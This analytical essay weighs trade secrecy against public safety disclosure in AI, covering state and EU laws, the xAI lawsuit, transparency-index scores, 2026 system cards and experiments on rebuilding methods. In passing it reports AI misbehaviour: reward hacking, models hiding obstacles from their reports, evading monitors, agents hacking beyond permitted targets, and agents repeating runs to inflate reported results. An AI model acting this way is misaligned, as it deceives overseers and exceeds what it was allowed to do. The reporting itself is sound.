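Legislators have mostly accepted that developers have secrets and have tried to separate those secrets from safety findings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

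A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and the developer must keep the redacted text for five years. No official approves the redaction beforehand. The retained text matters mainly if there is a later investigation by the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

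Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers also report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The act exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, which removes the danger the vendors described. It does not require parameter counts, compute figures or a training recipe, so a company can comply without publishing the figures Google withheld.

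New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate them. Developers could redact the public safety protocol to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see a copy redacted only where federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that would bring it close to California's model, including on redaction. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

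The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to different readers. They must write technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and compute. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, can request this documentation and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive less information. The public gets a summary of the training content, which the act's preamble says should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

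The Commission's template for that summary, published in July 2025, requires developers to name large public datasets and list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. For data licensed from publishers, they need only say that they have such licences and what kinds of content are involved. Google said that information like the list of domains could help data poisoners, but European legislators evidently thought the risk acceptable for the largest sources.

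A separate code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, covers safety reporting for the most capable models. The developer gives the AI Office its full safety report, redacted only where national security law requires it. It publishes a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove from it sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. One of the thirteen independent experts who wrote the code, Bommasani, also leads the transparency index and was a lead writer of the California policy report, so the people who measure how much companies disclose also have a stake in the issue.

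When Wan and colleagues finished their index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and five had signed none of it. The other, xAI, had signed the chapter on safety and security, which commits it to showing regulators a complete safety report, but had refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. That choice fits the view that companies see less competitive harm in disclosing safety tests, at least to officials, than in disclosing what went into the model.

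### xAI's suit over training data

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no redaction clause like the one in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether any of it is protected by copyright or other intellectual-property rights, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it.

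xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. Its motion said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reported, and that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

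The constitutional argument depends on whether the information is a trade secret. American law can treat a trade secret as property, so a state that forces a company to publish one may be taking property without paying for it. xAI also argued that the law was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, since the state would not promise not to enforce the law against it. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the property claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract, and xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret under state or federal law. The judge wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard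 to find that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On the speech claim, he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely.

MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He did not rule out trade-secret protection for facts about datasets. A stronger filing might have described, under seal, a particular source that competitors do not use and explained which of the 12 topics would expose it. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), xAI had pointed to the sources and sizes of its datasets and to its cleaning practices, but these are categories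 that every developer has.

xAI appealed. It now argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect for their own models, while California replies that the company still hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. When the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional questions would still be open after it.

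In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the campaign group CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company's selection of material can be a valuable secret even if it owns none of the material. But the more a selection resembles everyone else's, the less there is to protect, and xAI hasn't publicly shown that its own is different.

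The conduct of xAI's competitors also counts against its claim. Hattingh points out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries under the same law. xAI published one too. The summaries are vague, though. OpenAI's covers all its systems at once, lists broad categories such as public material and data from partners, and says that collection began around 2018. If this is enough to comply, competitors learn almost nothing from AB 2013. Consumers, whom the state says the law will help to compare systems, also learn little. So does the public, which needs transparency laws to break the companies' monopoly on information, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A ruling that the summaries must be detailed would increase the public benefit and strengthen xAI's complaint.

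xAI has done no better in its suit against a competitor. It accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through departing staff, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend. In her view, xAI had first pointed to little more than eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and its new allegations tried to make routine hiring questions look improper, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The two cases raise different legal questions, but in both xAI lost for want of particulars.

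Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts declined to order access to its source code in 21 of the 24 cases where access was contested. In one of them, a California court reasoned that the defence already had the published articles and patents describing the method. Cen and colleagues call the result a "Catch-22" because the person asking for access must first show a need for it, which is hard to do without seeing the code.

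In 2016, a federal court ordered the release of the source code for a similar program, FST. An audit then found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation had not disclosed this choice. A New Jersey appeals court cited this history in 2021 when it granted a defendant access to TrueAllele's code. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that the program worked. System cards raise a similar problem, because the company that built the model usually also designs most of the tests and writes up the results.

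### Other motives for silence

Other motives for secrecy leave different evidence, and the threat of copyright suits is the easiest to see. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors. The judge had held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The costly information was therefore the source of the books, from which a rival would have learned very little about how to build a better model.

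That settlement also gives other developers a reason to hide their data sources, regardless of competition. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so anyone can download the models and inspect their architecture. Each company met three of the index's four indicators on basic information about the model, but no more than a third of those on data acquisition. Fear of lawsuits could explain that gap, as could a wish to protect a valuable data recipe, but a wish to hide the design could not.

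In court, developers' competitive and legal motives for secrecy merge. Cen and colleagues list trade secrecy among the arguments that developers have used to resist producing evidence in two copyright cases, *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The argument may be sincere, since training data can be both valuable and unlawfully obtained. But legislators who accept it as a reason for public secrecy will sometimes also protect a defendant from copyright holders it owes damages. Confidential disclosure to a court or regulator would protect the trade secret without hiding any infringement.

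Security is a more respectable reason for withholding details, and sometimes a sound one, as when the details would help someone break a safeguard, but companies apply it unevenly. Eight of the 13 developers in the index described how they prevent theft of their models' weights, a subject on which one might expect the most caution. The eight included Google and Anthropic, which both cite security to justify other omissions. Wan and colleagues argue that a description at the level they asked for does little or no harm to security, and the two companies' disclosures suggest that they agree.

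A bad result can also embarrass a company or expose it to liability. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish capability scores because good scores help sell the product, while risk reports may invite lawsuits from harmed customers. In 2025, 12 of the 13 developers published capability evaluations and only four published risk evaluations at release. Competition is a poor explanation for that difference, because rivals learn at least as much about the state of the race from a capability score as from a safety score.

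Writing disclosures also takes effort. Seven companies declined to take part in the index. One said its team was too busy, another that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and a third that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies serving businesses. Companies that took part in the 2024 edition made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several revealed their FLOPs and hardware for the first time. In 2025, after seeing their provisional scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

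Some of those changes only cleared up misunderstandings. But information that a company releases after a few emails from an academic can't have been a closely guarded secret, and companies probably left much of it out through neglect. Google left its compute figures blank throughout the same exchange and gave a written explanation. Those figures are much more likely to be real secrets, although Google has not yet estimated how much releasing them would harm it.

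## What developers publish and what they leave out

Google has not estimated how much releasing its compute figures would harm it competitively, but other developers have published theirs. If a serious competitor publishes a fact about its model and does not seem to suffer for it, disclosing that fact probably does little harm. However, a company's decision to publish shows only that it expects to gain more than it loses, and a company that benefits from a reputation for openness may give away something quite valuable. The best evidence therefore comes from companies that compete at the frontier and gain little from publishing the item in question.

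### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index records many such decisions. Of its 100 questions, 34 cover what the developer put into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, its abilities, the risks the developer tested for and the safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, for what, and under which rules. The researchers often ask only about the largest items, so a company can earn the point for licensed data by naming its five biggest sources. They are stricter about tests, and give credit for letting outsiders reproduce a safety test only if the company publishes the code and the prompts.

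A company that takes part agrees with the researchers on which model is its flagship before it fills in the form. For the companies that did not take part in 2025, the researchers and an AI agent searched websites, papers and regulatory filings. Two researchers then score each answer separately. In 2025 they scored 1,300 answers, agreed on 89 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. A company's total is the number of questions on which it earned a point.

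A developer can earn a point without disclosing the information the point covers. Under the 2025 rules, a developer that trains on rented machines can earn the point for energy use by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the cloud company that has it.

In 2023 the ten companies in the index averaged 37 points, and the best scored 54. A company that matched the most open of the ten on each of the 100 indicators would have scored 82. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, lists no later edition, so the newest scores describe models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their developers have since replaced.

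| Company | Total, 2025 (of 100) | Points for data and compute (of 26) | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 18 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 13 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 5 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | Both | Company |
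| DeepSeek | 32 | 7 | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 4 | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | Both | Researchers |

The average scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Several are now stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by listing a capability as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it deliberately trained for. The researchers also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) with an average of 21.5. Without them the 2025 average is 49, which removes about half of the fall, though the 2024 average also included five companies that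 the researchers did not score again. Only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

### What nearly everyone withholds

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's lead researchers, lists four topics as the most opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society. Companies earned 15 per cent of the points for basic properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, 26 per cent for compute, 25 per cent for use, and 29 per cent for effects on society.

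A rival could use a full account of a developer's data and compute to build a better model. It could do much less with figures on a product's users in each country, although it might learn which customers to pursue. Fear of imitation therefore can't explain everything developers leave out. Many companies may find it tedious to collect usage statistics, or prefer that investors not see them.

The companies with the most to lose do seem more guarded about their inputs. Five of the 13, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their total scores, from 31 to 46, put them in the middle of the table. On average, they scored considerably worse than the other eight on what goes into a model and slightly better on what happens after release. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have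 no reason to aim for a high one. That would explain the middling totals but not the imbalance between topics, which one would expect if secrets about data and compute were worth more to these companies.

Companies that have withdrawn information are also instructive, because they have experience of disclosing it. When AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute in 2025, it also stopped publishing its energy use and carbon emissions. That makes sense if the aim was to hide the compute, since a rival could have estimated it from either of the other figures. The omission was not an oversight by a company that had lost interest, because AI21's score rose by 19 points while it discussed its first marks with the researchers, more than any other company's, and it still did not restore the figures.

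Meta's reasons for disclosing less are harder to determine. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, it had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, after releasing its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Its total fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Meta may have decided that its earlier reports had helped competitors too much, but it was also reorganising at the time, and outsiders can't tell whether it changed its policy or just never got round to writing the report. It continued to publish the model's weights, which are far more useful to a competitor than most reports. Google did publish a report for Gemini 2.5, but British lawmakers criticised the delay.

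### Comparing close rivals

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a better test than any average, because they sell similar products to similar customers. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI scored 35. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI disclosed, and 13 that OpenAI did not.

Judging from the scores by topic, seven of those 13 concern how people use the models, the effects of that use, or the rules for users and for the model's behaviour. Two concern where the training data came from, two concern outsiders' access to the model, one concerns how Anthropic releases models, and one concerns the model's basic properties. Those on use are probably the most commercially interesting. A rival's product team could learn something from Anthropic's published analyses of a million consumer conversations and of the economic tasks that people do with Claude. Wan and colleagues nevertheless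 describe Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. It might have grown faster if it had published less, but any harm was evidently small.

Neither company earned any points for compute or for the properties of its data. Both may believe that disclosing this information would hurt them competitively, though fear of copyright suits would also explain why they withheld information about data.

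DeepSeek went further than either. It disclosed the hardware for its R1 model's final training run, how long the run took, who owned the machines and how it divided its computing power among teams. A competitor can estimate the total compute fairly well from the hardware and the duration. DeepSeek has stayed among the leading Chinese developers, but it had less to protect than a company that sells access, because releasing its weights had already revealed the finished model's design.

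### Why IBM proves less than it seems to

IBM met 95 indicators, including six that no other company met. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to release code for training the model. IBM remains in business, which, taken at face value, suggests that a company can publish nearly everything on the list with little competitive harm.

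IBM, however, sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21, which came second and third. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know where the data came from. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data. IBM uses its openness about data as a selling point, so it might publish this information even if doing so helped a competitor considerably.

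Amazon complicates this explanation because it also sells mainly to businesses, yet it earned only three of the 26 points for data and compute, two fewer than Google. One difference is that Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has a very large computing business, while IBM, Writer and AI21 are not competing to build the most capable model and so have fewer methods that the leading developers want.

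Scores also depend on the effort put into reporting and finding information. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of that gap is self-selection, since companies that care about transparency are more likely to write a report. But part of it exists because published information is hard to find. For the six companies without reports, the AI agent found information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Both surely missed some facts, which count as secret even though a more patient competitor could find them.

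The index is therefore most useful for identifying items that developers can disclose with little competitive harm. When Anthropic publishes its testing thresholds or the names of its outside evaluators, those disclosures probably do little harm. When only IBM publishes an item, the score does not help determine whether disclosing it would do much harm.

### Inside the system cards of late 2026

The index measures whether a company discloses something, not how useful the disclosure is, so that has to be judged from the cards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers training in two short paragraphs, but has 23 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend) and 28 on monitorability (how well an overseer who reads the model's written reasoning can catch it misbehaving). The assessment of dangerous capabilities does not begin until page 71.

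OpenAI has been this brief about training for some time. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, described the training data in one sentence, as a mix of public information, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Anthropic's training summary is just as short and has not grown either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the new summary and earlier ones. Because developers have already taken most of the engineering out of these documents, a rival who wants to learn how they built a model has to look in the safety chapters.

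Safety disclosures contain a little information that could help competitors. OpenAI's alignment chapter has about a page on a training method it calls alignment values training. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on reward hacking during training, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. A list of the exploited graders and the fixes that worked would save a competitor some failed attempts, but a figure for how often reward hacking happened would be of no use to it.

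The section with the clearest competitive value concerns distillation. OpenAI said in its GPT-6.2 card, published on November 17, that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Describing in detail how the company detects distillers would show them what to avoid, so even a company devoted to openness should keep this section short. The public loses little from this, except for people trying to judge whether dangerous abilities could spread to a copy without safeguards.

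Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's June 2026 system card was 319 pages long, and that the company also introduced countermeasures to stop rivals from using the model for advanced work on training frontier models. This suggests that Anthropic sees a greater competitive threat in rivals' use of the model than in publishing details about it.

| Contents of a card | Example from 2026 | Use to a rival | Use to an outsider judging risk |
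|---|---|---|---|
| Training summary | Two short paragraphs for GPT-6 Astra | Almost none at this length | Little |
| Safety training | A page on alignment values training | Some, more if detailed | Moderate |
| Defences against distillation | A section in the GPT-6.2 card | High if detailed | Little |
| Findings of bad behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests | Sales material | High |
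| Design of tests | Anthropic's biology exercise | Saves some design time | High |
| Public benchmark scores | GPT-6 Astra's 98 per cent on a mathematics test | Almost none after release | Moderate |
| Distance from a danger threshold | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings | Small | High |

Publishing findings of bad model behaviour can hurt a company even when its rivals learn nothing from them. Mowshowitz lists several such findings from the GPT-6.2 card. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI had to adjust the models' refusals after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A competitor's sales staff could quote these findings to customers. The harm comes from customers learning the truth about the product, which trade-secret law is not meant to prevent.

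### Test items, methods and effort

An evaluation consists of its test items, its method and the effort that went into running it. Each has a different value to a rival, though companies often speak of their evaluations as a single asset.

Test items, the actual questions and tasks, lose their value if a model trains on them, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. Test authors try to prevent this by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how well such precautions work. A developer that publishes a private test has to write another one, while its rivals gain a few hundred practice questions, very few compared with the tasks they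 already train on. Keeping the items private mainly keeps the test accurate, which matters as much to the public as to the company.

Tests that generate their own items are worth more. OpenAI's Astra card includes mental-health tests in which software plays a difficult user and can hold any number of conversations. A rival with that software and its grader could train a model directly on the conversations instead of spending months building its own tools.

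A competitor can often reuse a test's method, meaning the idea behind it, after reading a paragraph. For example, one of OpenAI's tests for deception gives the model a broken search tool, and any competent team could build something similar in a few days. Developers frequently encourage such reuse. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, for anyone to use, and Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour. If rivals adopt a company's test, their scores can be compared with its own, and the company has set the initial standard for a good result.

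A company that withheld a description of its methods would hide them more effectively from the public than from its competitors, because methods already move between the companies by other routes. Anthropic has an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and OpenAI has a version too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests both companies' models and carries its experience from one to the other. In its June card, Anthropic also credited the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to a biology test.

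A published method can be easy to understand but hard to carry out. Five pages of OpenAI's Astra card describe how the company forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. Another developer can borrow the idea but doesn't have OpenAI's traffic. For the biology exercise in its November card, Anthropic gave teams with access to Mythos 5.2 a task and 16 hours to work on it. Experts then graded the results and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. Another developer could learn this design from a single paragraph but would need months to find the experts.

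The effort put into drawing out a model's abilities matters most to outsiders, and a small calculation shows how much it can change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a system on 5 per cent of its attempts. If the testers allow one attempt per system, it will succeed on about 5 per cent of systems. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64 per cent for 20 attempts and more than 99 per cent for 100. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts faces a very different model from the one in a report that allowed a single attempt and didn't mention it.

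Much of the information about how a model was tested wouldn't help a rival build anything. It consists of numbers and yes-or-no answers, such as the number of attempts, the time allowed, whether the testers had removed the model's refusals and whether they had trained it specially for the task. The techniques could help a rival, because a good set of instructions and tools around a model can raise its performance in products as well as in tests. The vendors who sell to American agencies described such instructions as their competitive edge. A developer could publish how much effort went into testing and keep the techniques secret, or show them only to an evaluator.

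In November, Anthropic disclosed some information of this kind when it reported that the teams in the biology exercise had run into significant operational problems. Some of these were caused by the product and its tools and not necessarily by the model, so the results may understate what a better-equipped team could do. Disclosing these problems did not help competitors, and readers need the information to judge whether the exercise was a fair test.

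### Scores that companies advertise and scores that they don't

Developers put their best public benchmark scores at the top of their announcements. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Companies would not advertise such figures if they feared the effect on their rivals.

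Developers also put good safety results where customers will see them. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI put both figures in the launch post, but it put the evidence that GPT-6.2 had become worse at reporting obstacles in a system card, which far fewer customers would read.

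Scores near 100 per cent also reveal less about a company's lead than they appear to, because a model that gets 99.9 per cent might be just good enough for the test or far beyond it, and a rival with the same score can't tell which. As models approach the maximum score on public tests, results from in-house indexes and expert exercises reveal more, and competitors can't easily reproduce them.

Competitors also can't measure abilities that safeguards block. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and offers the less restricted Mythos only to organisations that apply and qualify. A rival can buy Fable and test its coding, but it has to rely largely on the system card to learn the model's full ability in hacking or biology. Outsiders most want to know about these same abilities, so here the public's interest in disclosure does conflict with the developer's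 interest in secrecy. The conflict is mild, because rivals can use Fable, which has the same underlying model, to judge roughly how strong that model is in general.

Benchmark scores reveal more when a model is not on general sale, because rivals cannot test it themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview that reported a "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", though it did not put the model on general sale. Rivals could see from the card how far ahead Anthropic was. This suggests that Anthropic valued the publicity, or the warning to people who defend computer networks, more than keeping its lead secret. In November, OpenAI was less direct. It described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was deploying externally that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That left open whether an internal model had met the threshold earlier,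 which rivals would want to know.

How far a model falls below a danger threshold is less sensitive, but developers often report it in a form that readers can't use. In Anthropic's biology exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the conclusion. Competitors would gain almost nothing from that number, but publishing it would oblige Anthropic to act when a model reached it. That obligation explains the omission better than competition does.

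Forecasts probably have the most value to a rival, because they show where a company expects to be when the rival's next model arrives. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A year's research would take a little over six months at the lower figure and four months at the higher one. Competitors planning their spending and regulators judging how much time is left to prepare would both want to know which figure is right. They cannot tell from the published range, and Anthropic has redacted part of its own evidence from its public reports.

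## Experiments on copying from descriptions and from outputs

System cards now contain so little engineering detail that they can't show how much a fuller account would hurt a developer's competitive position. Estimating that harm requires knowing how much a competitor gains from reading about a method, and how that compares with what it could gain from buying access to the finished model. Nobody has tested this with a frontier company's real secrets. But researchers have tested whether people and AI agents can rebuild published work from a description, and how much of one model's ability another model acquires when trained on its answers.

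### What knowing a method is worth

The closest thing to a controlled test of a description's value is an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch tested whether AI agents could discover a training method as good as one human researchers had recently found (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Some of the agents knew the human method and some didn't, so the results also give some indication of how useful that knowledge was.

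The human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper published in January. In standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model receives only a score for each attempt, so it learns nothing from a problem until it first solves it. SDPO also uses any feedback that comes with the score, such as the error message from a program that failed. With this feedback in front of it, the same model goes back over its own attempt and estimates how likely it would now be to write each token. Training then moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the training signal for each token is

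log (probability with the feedback / probability without it)

Suppose the model wrote a token with probability 0.4, but would give it only 0.1 after reading the error message. The signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes that token less likely. If the probability had risen to 0.8, the signal would be about +0.7. The model is its own teacher, so despite its name, the method doesn't copy anyone else's model.

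The core idea of SDPO can be stated in one sentence, so it is a good stand-in for the kind of secret a developer might give away in a technical report. Epoch gave two models that had not been exposed to the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour). That comes to $7,500 per model at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The agents had no internet access. Epoch told them to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, then calculated what share of SDPO's improvement they had achieved.

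On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the two methods after similar running times, the share fell to 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models had reported better results, which they got by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the random differences between them. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training).

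The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Epoch found signs that they had memorised details of it. Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, got several bad results and abandoned the attempt. Neither matched the original. Epoch also gave the paper to the older Fable 5, which still fell short.

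The difference between Astra's higher score and Sol's 15 per cent is not a reliable measure of the value of knowing the method. Astra is also a newer and more capable model, and might have done better without having seen the paper. Nobody knows how much of the paper it remembered. A clean test would give one model the same task with and without the description. Epoch's trial with Fable 5 and the paper's text comes closest, but it involved one model and one method. Differences of a few points could also be due to luck, as the models showed when they searched for good runs.

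One finding doesn't depend on that subtraction. Fable 5.1 knew the idea but could not make it work with several thousand dollars' worth of computing, so a description alone was not enough. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

Human researchers found SDPO easier to use. By April 2026, *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) had combined it with an older method, using the older method on the model's correct attempts and SDPO on its incorrect ones. In May, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* modified it in another way. Outside teams with a full paper to work from were therefore able to get the method running and improve on it within three or four months. How much time the description saved them is harder to measure, because it depends on how long they would have taken to think of the idea themselves.

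An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect suggests that for some kinds of progress the answer might be "not very long". The company gave agents a narrower task, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from a version that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. In up to nine days without internet access, they closed part of the gap, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

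Fable 5 got almost nowhere in Epoch's test but did well in Prime Intellect's. Prime Intellect's test gave it a clear number to reduce, the step count, and it could do so by combining known tricks, whereas Epoch's required a new idea. If that explains the difference, a well-tuned mixture of familiar techniques is losing value as a secret, because a competitor can use agents to tune its own, while a new idea keeps its value longer. Much of what a developer leaves out of its technical report is probably tuning, though outsiders can only guess at the proportion.

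### Rebuilding results from a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a task similar to the one a competitor faces when reading a technical report. The OpenAI team chose 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. An agent had to reproduce each paper's results from the text, writing all the code itself without seeing the original code. A separate computer then ran the agent's programs from a clean start.

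The team wrote the marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 small requirements, each marked pass or fail, and the marks are weighted and combined up a tree. For example, if writing the right code counts for a quarter of a result, running it for another quarter, and getting the published figures for half, an agent that writes and runs the code correctly but gets the wrong figures scores 50 per cent for that result.

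The best agent in 2025, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, Starace and colleagues also tested people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. After 48 hours of work, the best of their three attempts scored 41.4 per cent, against 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1 model. Skilled readers with the complete paper therefore earned less than half of the available marks in that time.

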